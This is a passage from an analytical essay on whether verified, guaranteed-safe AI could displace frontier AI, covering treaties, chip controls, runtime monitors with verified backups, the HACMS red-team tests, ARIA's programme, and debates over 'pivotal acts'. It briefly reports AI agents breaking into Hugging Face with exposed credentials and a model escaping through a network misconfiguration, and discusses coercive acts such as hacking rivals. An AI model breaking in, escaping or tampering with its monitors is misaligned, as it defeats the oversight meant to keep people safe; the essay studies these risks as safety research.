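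The replacement of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) is the most encouraging precedent. Companies used these chemicals in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and to clean circuits, but scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed that industrial countries would halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s, although some uses had no substitute yet.

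A few months later AT&T, which made telephone equipment, showed that it could clean circuit boards with a solvent based on terpenes, compounds found in citrus peel. Many manufacturers had considered CFCs essential for this work, and American military specifications had in effect required them. Government and industry then tested other cleaners against CFCs on the same circuit boards, which gave cautious buyers grounds to accept the alternatives. In 1990 governments agreed to end all use of the main CFCs by 2000.

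Here the law gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and demonstrating that substitutes worked made a stricter treaty easier to accept. But the new solvents did the same job as the old ones at a tolerable price, and producers such as DuPont could sell substitutes to their existing customers. Frontier developers would be much less willing to cooperate if a moonshot's system did less than their own products and belonged to someone else.

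Other demonstrations changed much less. SawStop's inventor had a working safety saw in 1999, but the technology is still optional. The seL4 team proved its kernel correct in 2009, and nearly all computers still run operating systems without such a proof. Most buyers did not think the protection was worth the price or the trouble of switching, and no government required it.

A guaranteed-safe controller that ran a power grid well for a year would persuade grid operators, but it would give a regulator little evidence about general-purpose AI. A frontier developer could plausibly claim that no alternative exists until a moonshot system did a good share of what the developer's customers pay for, on tasks chosen by independent testers. The testers would also need to attack the system, because a year without an accident is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe.

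### Would the lead move abroad?

Even if one country could require safer AI, its developers might lose their lead to companies elsewhere. This objection is strongest when the alignment tax is large, because a foreign rival would then gain years rather than weeks. The three main replies each answer it only partly.

The first is market access. The EU AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, so a foreign company has to comply or lose European customers. The Montreal Protocol similarly restricted CFC imports from countries that had not joined. But a company can use an AI model for its own research, or for its government, without selling it to anyone. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use for this reason, but a regulator has no access to a company that stays out of its market.

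Control of chips reaches further, because a developer needs chips whether or not it sells anything. A country with far more chips than its rival could also use a system that needed more computation without falling behind. American rules already restrict which chips China can buy. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent computing power in other countries.

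Enforcement has been uneven, however. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, though none had been shipped. Bessent's government also wants to keep the American lead, which he describes as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chip controls would help a moonshot only if a government was willing to give up some of that lead for safety.

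The third reply is that the United States and China could both adopt the safer system and each check that the other had done so. Their officials have begun to talk about AI, but not about anything this ambitious. After a summit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI). It was to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's foreign ministry confirmed plans for a channel to discuss AI incidents, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

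In November Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two governments were setting up the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting them to "exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release. After Trump and Xi met again that month, Bessent said they had agreed that a person should always be involved in major military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations, but he has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

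Even the incident channel needs institutions that do not fully exist. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but near enough to believe it can catch up.

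A successful moonshot might make verification somewhat easier, because each country could run its own proof checker on the other's system without having to trust the other's engineers. The countries would still have to agree on a world model and a specification, and inspectors would need access to data centres to confirm that the approved system was the one running there. Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared data centres, since a proof about one system gives no information about a hidden one.

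## Would it be enough to use verified AI only in critical infrastructure and other high-stakes settings?

If neither law nor a demonstration can make frontier developers switch to guaranteed-safe AI, its builders could instead limit sales to uses where failure would do serious damage, the task is narrow enough to model, and buyers already pay for assurance, as they do for aircraft and medical devices.

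The alignment tax is smaller in high-stakes settings, because proofs could replace some of the work that buyers there already pay for. Makers of aircraft software, for example, follow certification rules that greatly increase their costs. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) suggests that such companies could put some of this effort into verification instead, and might even save money. Delay probably matters less to buyers in high-stakes settings too. For products such as web-based entertainment, full proofs will probably always cost too much unless regulators, courts or insurers demand them.

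Using verified AI only in high-stakes settings would leave the general market using unverified AI, so it would reduce the overall danger only if the verified systems in a few industries also protected people from the unverified systems elsewhere.

### Putting a verified backup behind an unverified AI

A buyer in one of these industries may not need a proof about the AI itself. Ammann, who now directs ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, in which engineers certify how the three behave together. This allows the main controller to be a powerful AI that nobody can verify. The monitor checks the system's condition while it runs, and a simple, verified backup takes over before the system leaves the range of conditions in which the backup can keep it safe.

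Suppose that an AI flies a delivery drone that must stay inside a square field one kilometre across. The monitor measures the drone's position and speed ten times a second. The backup can only brake and hover. The monitor has to hand over control while there is still room to stop, even if the AI accelerates towards the boundary until the next check. The distance needed is

vτ + ½aτ² + (v + aτ)² / (2b)

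where v is the drone's speed, τ is the time between checks, a is its maximum acceleration and b is the braking that the engineers can guarantee. If a and b are both 5 metres per second squared, the drone needs 44 metres at a speed of 20 metres per second, but less than 4 metres at a speed of 5.

The AI therefore can't fly towards the boundary at full speed within 44 metres of it, a strip that makes up 17% of the field, though it can still fly there slowly. If gusts of wind halve the braking that the engineers can guarantee, the strip widens to 86 metres, or 31% of the field. Uncertainty about the world reduces performance even if the AI itself is excellent.

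The engineers have to prove that the monitor calculates the distance correctly, that the backup stops the drone within it and that the AI cannot tamper with either. They do not have to prove anything about the AI itself, so it doesn't matter that current verifiers cannot handle a network as large as a frontier model. The proofs still depend on the model of the drone and the wind, so Ammann also wants monitors that compare sensor readings with that model's predictions and warn people when the two differ.

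A short formula is enough to show that a drone is safe, but not that a power grid with thousands of variables is. For such systems, Ammann suggests using AI to search for a "neural certificate", a function that a small program can check and whose existence implies that the system is safe.

This design works only if the monitor can measure how close the system is to danger and the backup has a safe action to take, such as making a drone hover or a train stop. An AI adviser could stop giving advice, but no monitor can calculate how close a particular piece of advice is to causing a disaster.

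### What attackers could do to a verified helicopter

The best evidence that verified software can protect a real machine comes from HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Researchers tried to make vehicles resistant to remote attack, starting with a small quadcopter and then moving to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can also carry two pilots. The final demonstration took place in April 2017, according to Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM*.

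Professional attackers tested the vehicles before the work began and again at the end of each phase. They could read all the documents and source code and usually had six weeks.

| Vehicle | What the attackers had | What they achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original quadcopter | Source code and documents | Took control in flight and shut out the operator |
| Quadcopter with new software | Source code and documents | Found no way in |
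| Quadcopter and helicopter with separated software | Full control of the part that ran the camera | Disabled the camera software, but not the flight |
| Helicopter with a verified boundary monitor | Malware from a dishonest mechanic or hidden in a camera | Could not send it outside its permitted area |

For the quadcopter, the researchers proved that its new software had no memory errors, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials, and that a valid command that arrived would eventually reach the motor controller. They did not prove that all the flight software was correct. They later used the verified seL4 kernel to separate critical software from the rest. Last, they added a boundary monitor, which works much like the one in the drone example. They proved that the monitor was correct and used seL4 to prevent tampering with it.

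The programme achieved this without an obvious loss of performance in the helicopter, whose safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. The first secure quadcopter had only about 80% of the original's ability to follow a route by satellite navigation. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the attackers also failed against the helicopter while two test pilots were on board, and that later attacks on the quadcopter failed, including those in a public challenge at a hacking conference.

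These accounts come from the agency and the programme's own managers, so they may be somewhat favourable. The tests also excluded physical attacks, and the researchers assumed the hardware worked correctly. Six weeks without a successful attack is weak evidence about what AI could find today. The proofs are better evidence because they do not depend on the attackers' skill, but their guarantees hold only if their assumptions are true.

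### How ARIA's programme changed its aim

The original plan for ARIA's £59 million programme was to use gatekeepers in a few industries. ARIA says it asked for applications in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, wanted these niches to be only a beginning. He hoped that useful products with mathematical guarantees would help build agreement that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers.

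Mainstream AI advanced faster than Dalrymple expected. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for machine-learning research shortly before applications closed. Up to five teams had already spent three and a half months preparing proposals in a first phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he would probably have chosen none of them, because a dedicated team seemed much less valuable once he expected frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway.

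ARIA then dropped the planned second phase of its work on physical systems such as power grids, though existing projects could finish. ARIA says it did this because progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If companies had kept their most powerful models off the market, a gatekeeper might have been the only way for most customers to benefit from them. Once customers could buy such models directly, a gatekeeper had to compete with direct access.

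The revised thesis of May 2026 moves the £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. Because Ammann considers timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely, the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It planned to spend £20 million on three to six teams that build security software with machine-checked proofs, and on one independent team of attackers. After every six weeks of building, the attackers get a week to try to break each system.

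The original plan used proofs to restrain a powerful AI. In the new plan, AI helps write proofs that protect ordinary software from attackers, who may also use AI. Frontier developers do not have to adopt anything for this to work, but it does not change their models.

There is little evidence yet about how well either plan works in practice. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built mathematical models of the process and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products, which is useful preparation, but it has not yet deployed a controller with a guarantee. ARIA also lists 22 theory projects, seven of which have closed. Two of the funded researchers, Capucci and Myers, published a paper in April 2026 on combining safety certificates for separate parts of a system. Combining certificates could help verify a power grid,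 which is too large to verify in one piece. ARIA had not announced its cybersecurity teams by November 2026.

### Would hardened systems limit the damage?

ARIA's call for proposals gives the main argument for resilience. A defender usually has to protect every way into a system, while an attacker needs only one working sequence of flaws. AI adds to the attacker's advantage by making flaws easier to find. Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an unusually secure operating system.

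ARIA thinks defenders could still gain the advantage. An attack through a network works by making software do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the software may do and prove that it does nothing else, such an attacker has no flaw to exploit. A proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, rather than removing known ones one at a time as patching does.

The benefit of verifying only some software depends heavily on where that software sits. Suppose a company has ten independent ways into its network, and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each. An attacker who tries all ten succeeds 89% of the time. Perfectly verifying five of them reduces this only to 67%, and verifying nine still leaves 20%. But if all ten lead to the company's machinery through a single gateway, perfectly verifying that gateway protects the machinery from attacks through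 any of them.

ARIA therefore looks for "choke-points" and for components that operators can add without replacing their old equipment. Dalrymple's main idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between sites in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These connections once used dedicated wires and now often use the internet. Another suggestion in the call is verified software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to one another and reliably cuts off any device that loses permission.

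This kind of protection could also be useful inside AI companies. The HACMS attackers who controlled the camera software were in much the same position as an AI agent with full control of a sealed part of a computer. ARIA wants proofs for the software that runs AI models, including proofs that one customer's data cannot leak to another and that nobody can steal or alter a model's weights. A frontier developer might readily adopt such software because it would protect a valuable product without making the model less capable.

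### What attackers would do instead

Stopping every attack on software would still leave most cybercrime. ARIA estimates that attacks which don't rely on deceiving people or compromising suppliers account for 30% to 40% of the total cost. It cites an estimate that cybercrime cost £5 trillion worldwide in 2020, which would put the cost of these attacks at £1.5 trillion to £2 trillion. The figures are rough, but if the remaining 60% to 70% is even approximately right, attackers have plenty of alternatives to attacking software.

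A proof about a program does not help if somebody leaves the password where an attacker can find it. In the incidents at OpenAI, the agents that broke into Hugging Face used exposed credentials as well as unknown software flaws, and the model that escaped in September exploited a mistake in network settings. Verified software that calculates network settings from an approved policy might prevent some mistakes in the settings, but not mistakes in the policy.

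Flaws also tend to remain in whatever the proof leaves out. Fisher and colleagues describe a project that tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. About six years of computing time turned up no errors in the verified middle of CompCert, but the tests did find errors in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. This is impressive evidence that proof works, and it also shows that an attacker should look for flaws in the unverified parts.

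Protecting a few industries also leaves everyone else exposed. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Ordinary repairs can help more of these systems sooner than proofs can. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that two British pilot projects had helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Such repairs give weaker protection than a proof, but the systems' owners don't have to replace anything.

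### Dangers outside the niche

The more serious objection is that an AI may not need to attack infrastructure to cause a catastrophe. It could help someone design a pathogen, or gain power by persuading people to give it control. A verified power grid would prevent neither. Safe players in Dalrymple's game gave up unverified general systems, but using verified AI only in high-stakes settings would leave those systems running.

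Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, with 3 percentage points from attacks on infrastructure and 7 from everything else. If hardening infrastructure prevents two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the total falls to 8%. That reduction would be well worth paying for, but an 8% chance of catastrophe would still not be safe.

Verified AI could help more in a different niche. A DNA synthesiser that provably refuses to make any listed pathogen protects people from a general AI outside the niche, because the restriction applies to anyone who orders DNA from that machine, including the AI. A verified controller for a factory mainly protects the factory. Customers will tend to pay for protection against their own accidents, since they bear the cost, but governments might have to pay for protecting the public, as they do for other public goods.

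Niche use could also increase some risks. A grid operator that had refused to use AI might accept it once a verified backup was available, which would give AI control of machinery it did not control before. If the backup's model of the grid was wrong, the grid could fail in a new way. The public might also worry less about general AI after hearing that critical infrastructure was safe.

### Do niches grow?

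A small market could lead to a much larger one. Fisher and colleagues hoped that military buyers would start to require proofs, that contractors would learn to supply them, and that the same companies would then use those skills to make safer insulin pumps and pacemakers. But the programming language Ada survived in aviation and other demanding fields without becoming common elsewhere, and verified software has also spread slowly.

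Eight years after HACMS ended, DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025) acknowledged that complexity had, until recently, kept verified software from wide use even in the defence industry. The remaining drawbacks it lists include a shortage of trained people, a steep learning curve, and less polished tools that need more upfront investment. *DARPA convenes colloquium to advance rigorous cybersecurity techniques* (Daigle, 2025) reports that more than 300 people attended a meeting meant to encourage widespread adoption.

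The US government is still paying for much of the spread of these tools. DARPA's *Resilient Software Systems Capstone* describes a programme that funds their transfer to the US military. The air force joined first, with its MQ-9 Reaper drone, and DARPA says that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the National Archives already use some of the tools. Adoption is growing, but mostly among public bodies with unusually strong reasons to want security.

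Less demanding tools have found a larger commercial market. Fisher and colleagues give the example of Infer, which Facebook built to check its programmers' changes automatically. It checks a change in less than ten minutes, and programmers must deal with any problem it finds before submitting their code. However, it proves only that a program avoids a few common errors, not that it does what it should. An engineer at Amazon made another technique more appealing to colleagues by presenting it as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead of formal methods. Programmers seem to accept mathematical checking when it fits into their normal work and they aren't promised much.

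AI could now make stronger proofs easy enough to produce that they spread in the same way. Dalrymple also hopes that frontier developers will train their models on ARIA's free proof tools, because a proof checker is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Such training would help verified software grow beyond its niche, but it would also make mainstream AI more capable.

Verified AI would spread less easily than verified software. Almost every company uses operating systems, browsers and encryption, so one proof can be useful to millions of customers. But a verified controller for a drug supply chain would be no use to a hospital, which would need a different model.

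## Could a safe but weaker AI be used to stabilise the situation instead of competing?

A safe AI system that few people buy could still prevent a catastrophe if its owner used it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. This argument has three premises:

- One achievement could end the acute risk period, after which nobody could build a catastrophically unsafe AI.
- That achievement takes less ability than competing with the best AI at everything.
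- The owner can finish before a rival builds something dangerous.

The third premise holds only if the developer's lead covers both the delay in building the safer system and the time needed to use it. Suppose the system needs ten times as much computation as its rivals and computing capacity grows fivefold a year. The system would then arrive about 17 months late. A developer with a two-year lead would have about seven months to use it, while one with a six-month lead would be too late.

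People disagree most about the second premise.

### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about catastrophic risks from AI, calls such an achievement a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict because researchers are tempted to argue that almost any useful project might indirectly save the world.

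The entry compares AI development to dealing cards until either a good superintelligence (a red ace) or a disastrous one (a black ace) turns up. Raising the chance of a red ace from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, while raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer would not change that chance.

A very safe AI can be useless by this standard. Arbital gives the example of a system that can only prove theorems people have chosen in advance. A machine checks each proof and then discards it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. Nobody has found an obvious way to save the world with that knowledge. Anyone who proposes a limited AI therefore has to name a pivotal act it could perform and explain why an AI limited to that act would be much safer to build.

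In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that a pivotal act is necessary because restraint only delays disaster. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. His usual example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that run AI. He does not recommend this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power such an act would require.

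Yudkowsky accepts the first premise but rejects the second. If an AI is too weak to be dangerous, he asks, why can't people already do the same thing without it? He concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts".

### Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple was more hopeful about a limited system. He described one in 2022 under his online name, davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He wanted an AI that would help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without creating a catastrophic risk worse than the existing one. The plan depends on four claims:

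- People can build and fully understand a world model that is accurate enough for this one purpose.
- They can write limits in the terms of that model which make human survival very likely and still leave the AI a workable plan.
- A verifier can check the AI's plans against the model and the limits, and can do so soon enough that a sufficiently powerful coalition would prefer to switch to this method.
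- The AI can work for a fixed period without making decisions that nobody can later reverse. The coalition might choose a period of some decades, during which researchers would work on a fuller solution to alignment.

AI services would help people write the world model and state what they wanted. Other AI systems would then search for plans, while a verified simulator was used to check how each plan could go wrong. A program would choose a compromise between the participants' wishes, and the participants would vote on whether to use it. The approved system would make only high-level decisions and leave the details to short-lived systems with narrower tasks.

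These limits restrict the system's purpose and lifetime but do not make it weak. Dalrymple mentions an initial period in which it would build "planetary-scale infrastructure". One commenter objected that finding such a plan is essentially the task of building and aligning a general AI. A very capable search might also find a plan that satisfied the theorem's formal statement in a way nobody intended.

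Dalrymple expected that if any of his claims were false, people would find out before deploying the system, so the project would fail without causing a catastrophe. That seems right if the verifier cannot find a proof, but it is less convincing if the proof succeeds and the model is wrong. The xv6 researchers, for example, found the flaw in their crash-recovery theorem only after proving it.

In 2024 davidad added a note that his Safeguarded AI thesis had largely replaced this draft.

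### Which stabilising tasks could a bounded system do?

| Use | Ability needed | Could a bounded, verified system do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defence against rogue AI | Secure the world's software, and detect and disconnect hostile AI | The first part, gradually; the second probably not |
| Checking a treaty | Confirm that approved systems meet agreed rules | Mostly, if inspectors have access |
| Faster safety research | Prove stated claims, and choose which claims matter | The first part only |
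| Coercing rivals | Defeat capable people and AI systems that resist | Probably not |

The thesis for Dalrymple's programme lists defence against rogue AI as an eventual use of guaranteed-safe systems. Hardened software would help, but detecting a rogue AI is harder because nobody has a formal specification that distinguishes one from a human hacker or a legitimate program. A detector would also have to examine many kinds of data and need frequent updates, which would make it hard to verify and give the rogue AI ways to attack it.

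A bounded system is much better suited to checking a treaty. ARIA requires open licences for its modelling and proof tools partly so that countries or companies can eventually check certificates from one another's AI systems. A certificate would prove that a system complied with internationally agreed rules. The program that checks the certificate can be small and doesn't need to understand politics or outwit anyone. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden data centres.

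Safety research falls in between. An AI could safely prove theorems for researchers, but people would probably still have to decide what to prove, as they did for xv6. Arbital's more ambitious idea is to emulate fifty human researchers at 10,000 times human speed, which would let them do a century of work in under four days. At five times human speed, which is closer to what current hardware might allow, the same work would take 20 years.

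Coercion is the worst match for a verified system. It could mean hacking into rivals' computers, sending robots to destroy their chips, running media campaigns against them or threatening to do any of these. The rivals would try to deceive the system and fight back, so its builders would need a world model that covered this resistance. The builders would also have to prove that an AI designed to destroy property would destroy only the intended property.

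### Would planning such an act make the race worse?

In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, Andrew Critch (2022) argues that even intending to use AI against rivals does harm, long before anyone has an AI capable of it. He expects that a company with this plan would have to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and that other institutions would be reluctant to work with it. Its staff might also distrust one another. If it did build a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

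Competitors would also learn of the plan, for instance from people who changed jobs. They would have reason to fear for their property and even their safety, and would race harder to avoid being at the company's mercy.

An informal forum post, *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics*, suggests another reason for racing, though its author admits to not having checked the results carefully. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race, and the first to build a safe AI immediately controls all further development. Suppose building it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If one developer is already racing, the other adds no danger by joining, because only one of them will ever finish, and it gains an even chance of winning. If the winner could not stop the loser, a second attempt would raise the total risk to 19%, giving the second developer a reason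 to hold back.

Critch accepts that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AI that causes human extinction. But he denies that the first developer has to stop them itself. It could show its AI's abilities to influential outsiders who had not believed in them, and those outsiders could help regulate the technology. He also supports developing ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, as long as AI companies are not the ones planning to do it.

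Some commenters replied that supporters of pivotal acts have considered governments but doubt that anyone can persuade them. The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Within about three months of the attack on Hugging Face, the White House had an accord with six AI companies and a dialogue with China, but neither commits anyone to limiting AI development.

### Can a weak system do something that large?

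Yudkowsky gives two more reasons to think an AI able to perform a pivotal act could not be weak. The first is that abilities generalise. Developers cannot build an AI that can drive red cars but not blue ones, and an AI that could find and destroy every GPU would have skills that are dangerous in many other ways. The second is that the AI could not practise the act. An AI may learn a game from a million failed attempts, but people would notice and respond to the first failed attempt to destroy all GPUs. The AI would therefore have to apply what it had learned in safe conditions to a very different situation, and succeed the first time.

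These reasons are strong when one company is acting against everyone's wishes, but weaker when the user has legal authority. A company that wanted to inspect a rival's data centre without permission would need an AI that could break in. A government could send an inspector with a warrant, and would need AI only to check what the inspector found. Another of Critch's commenters wrote that plans that rely less on technical ability need more political ability, and vice versa.

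This also suggests an answer to Yudkowsky's question of why people can't already do what a weak AI could. Some things are possible but far too expensive, as proofs about whole operating systems usually were before AI agents could write them. If AI made it practical to verify the software in every large data centre, governments might accept a treaty they would now consider unenforceable. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that the treaty would then be the pivotal act, and that people would still have to negotiate it.

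The remaining objection is that a weaker system would lose to a stronger rival. Dalrymple's own game largely supports this, since a safe player nearly always loses to a mainstream one. A plan to defeat a mainstream developer with a safe but weaker system would therefore probably fail unless the safe developer had a long lead or far more computers.

### Stabilising by agreement

Critch prefers to divide the work among many institutions. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he imagines an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a network of devices can disable hardware that seems to be running rogue AI. He would call this a pivotal act if one company built all of it, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part. He thinks the process would be safer because the change would come in stages and frighten other developers less,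 though he does not claim that people will manage to coordinate it.

Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vague. He asked who would control the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world and what would happen to countries that refused. Any agreement that covered everyone would need to settle these reasonable questions. An agreement between the few countries and companies able to train frontier models could start with much less monitoring, but would have to expand as powerful AI became cheaper to build.

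In Dalrymple's game, mutual safety is also an agreement, so nobody has to defeat a stronger opponent. The agreement works only if the participants think mainstream AI is dangerous enough, and Dalrymple has become more optimistic about mainstream AI. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he says ordinary AI development will probably lead to systems that could end the acute risk period in a broadly acceptable way, though he still considers the remaining risk of 5% to 8% unacceptable.

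If players in his game used those figures instead of the original 50%, they would accept only a very short safe path. A path that kept 6% of AI's value in the meantime would have to end the acute risk period within about 18 months if the risk was 8%, or 10 months if it was 5%. Governments that consider a catastrophe much worse than lost profits might still accept a longer path.

### How much does arriving sooner help?

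Suppose that countries agree to a moratorium on more powerful AI while researchers finish a safer system. The 2026 essay that estimated the running costs of brain emulations includes a simple calculation of how much a faster project would help. If the moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, the chance that it lasts for the T months needed to build the system is

e^(−hT)

Finishing D months sooner makes a difference only if the moratorium would have collapsed during those D months. For a small D, the probability of this is about

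hDe^(−hT)

This is highest when h = 1/T, meaning that the moratorium lasts as long as the project on average, and its value is then D/(eT). The essay assumes that an emulation would take 12 months to build once AI could do most of the research, and that spending $100 million beforehand would save at most 0.3 months (nine days). The greatest possible benefit is therefore 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9%.

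The table compares this small speed-up with a much larger one, in which the project takes six months instead of 12:

| Chance of collapse per month | Chance of lasting 12 months | Gain from finishing nine days sooner | Gain from finishing in half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 0.3 points | 5 points |
| 8.3% | 37% | 0.9 points | 24 points |
| 30% | 3% | 0.2 points | 14 points |

A small speed-up helps little in any of these cases. If the moratorium is stable, the project will probably finish anyway, and if it is very unstable, finishing nine days sooner will rarely be enough. In the formula, the chance of success depends only on the product of h and T, so halving the monthly chance of collapse does as much good as halving the construction time. In the middle row, either would raise the chance of success from 37% to 61%. Funders should consider paying for treaty inspectors as well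 as scientists.

The essay then assumes a 1% chance that the world agrees to a moratorium and emulations prove useful, and that emulations would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points if they arrived in time. With a more typical timing benefit of 0.3%, the $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million. The last two assumptions are little more than guesses, so the result could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

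The timing formula has its own weaknesses. It treats an emulation as fully useful if it is ready a day before the moratorium collapses, but worthless if it is ready a day after. It also assumes that progress on the project has no effect on the moratorium. But governments might be more willing to wait if they saw that the safer system was nearly finished, so early demonstrations could reduce h as well as T.

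### What could an extra year or two achieve?

A slower pace is easier to agree on than a moratorium, and in 2026 people inside the industry began to call for slowing down. In July, employees called for pacing frontier development in a letter, and in September Dario Amodei of Anthropic did the same in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others. Evaluators might help enforce a slowdown, but they would not cause one by themselves.

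Pacing also gains less time than it seems to. If developers worked at half speed for two years, they would arrive only one year later than they otherwise would have. The next table shows what one or two years of real delay might do for different projects, using the estimates given for each of them earlier:

| Project | Time needed | One extra year | Two extra years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifying a small operating system | About 3 months | Enough | Enough |
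| Safer AI that needs 10 times the computation | 10 to 17 months behind its rivals | Perhaps enough | Enough |
| Safer AI that needs 100 times the computation | 1.7 to 2.9 years behind | Too short | Perhaps enough |
| Human brain emulation, once AI can do most of the research | 7 to 20 months | Perhaps enough | Enough if little goes wrong |
| Human brain emulation at the present pace | Until the late 2040s or later | Too short | Too short |
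| Dalrymple's safe path | 10 to 13 years | Too short | Too short |

The rows on computation assume that the safer developer's resources keep growing while its rivals' do not. If an agreement stopped everyone from adding chips, the safer system would not catch up, but people would still gain time to write world models and specifications.

For emulation, when a slowdown starts matters more than how long it lasts. A two-year slowdown starting now would make little difference to a project that might take decades. If it started once AI could do most of the research, two years might be enough to finish the project, but the agreement would have to let scientists use that AI while preventing anyone from building a better one.

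Dalrymple's path would take far more than two years, so participants would have to renew the agreement several times. They might therefore do best to spend the first year on tools for checking compliance. Those tools can be less capable than a general gatekeeper, and they would make each renewal easier to enforce.
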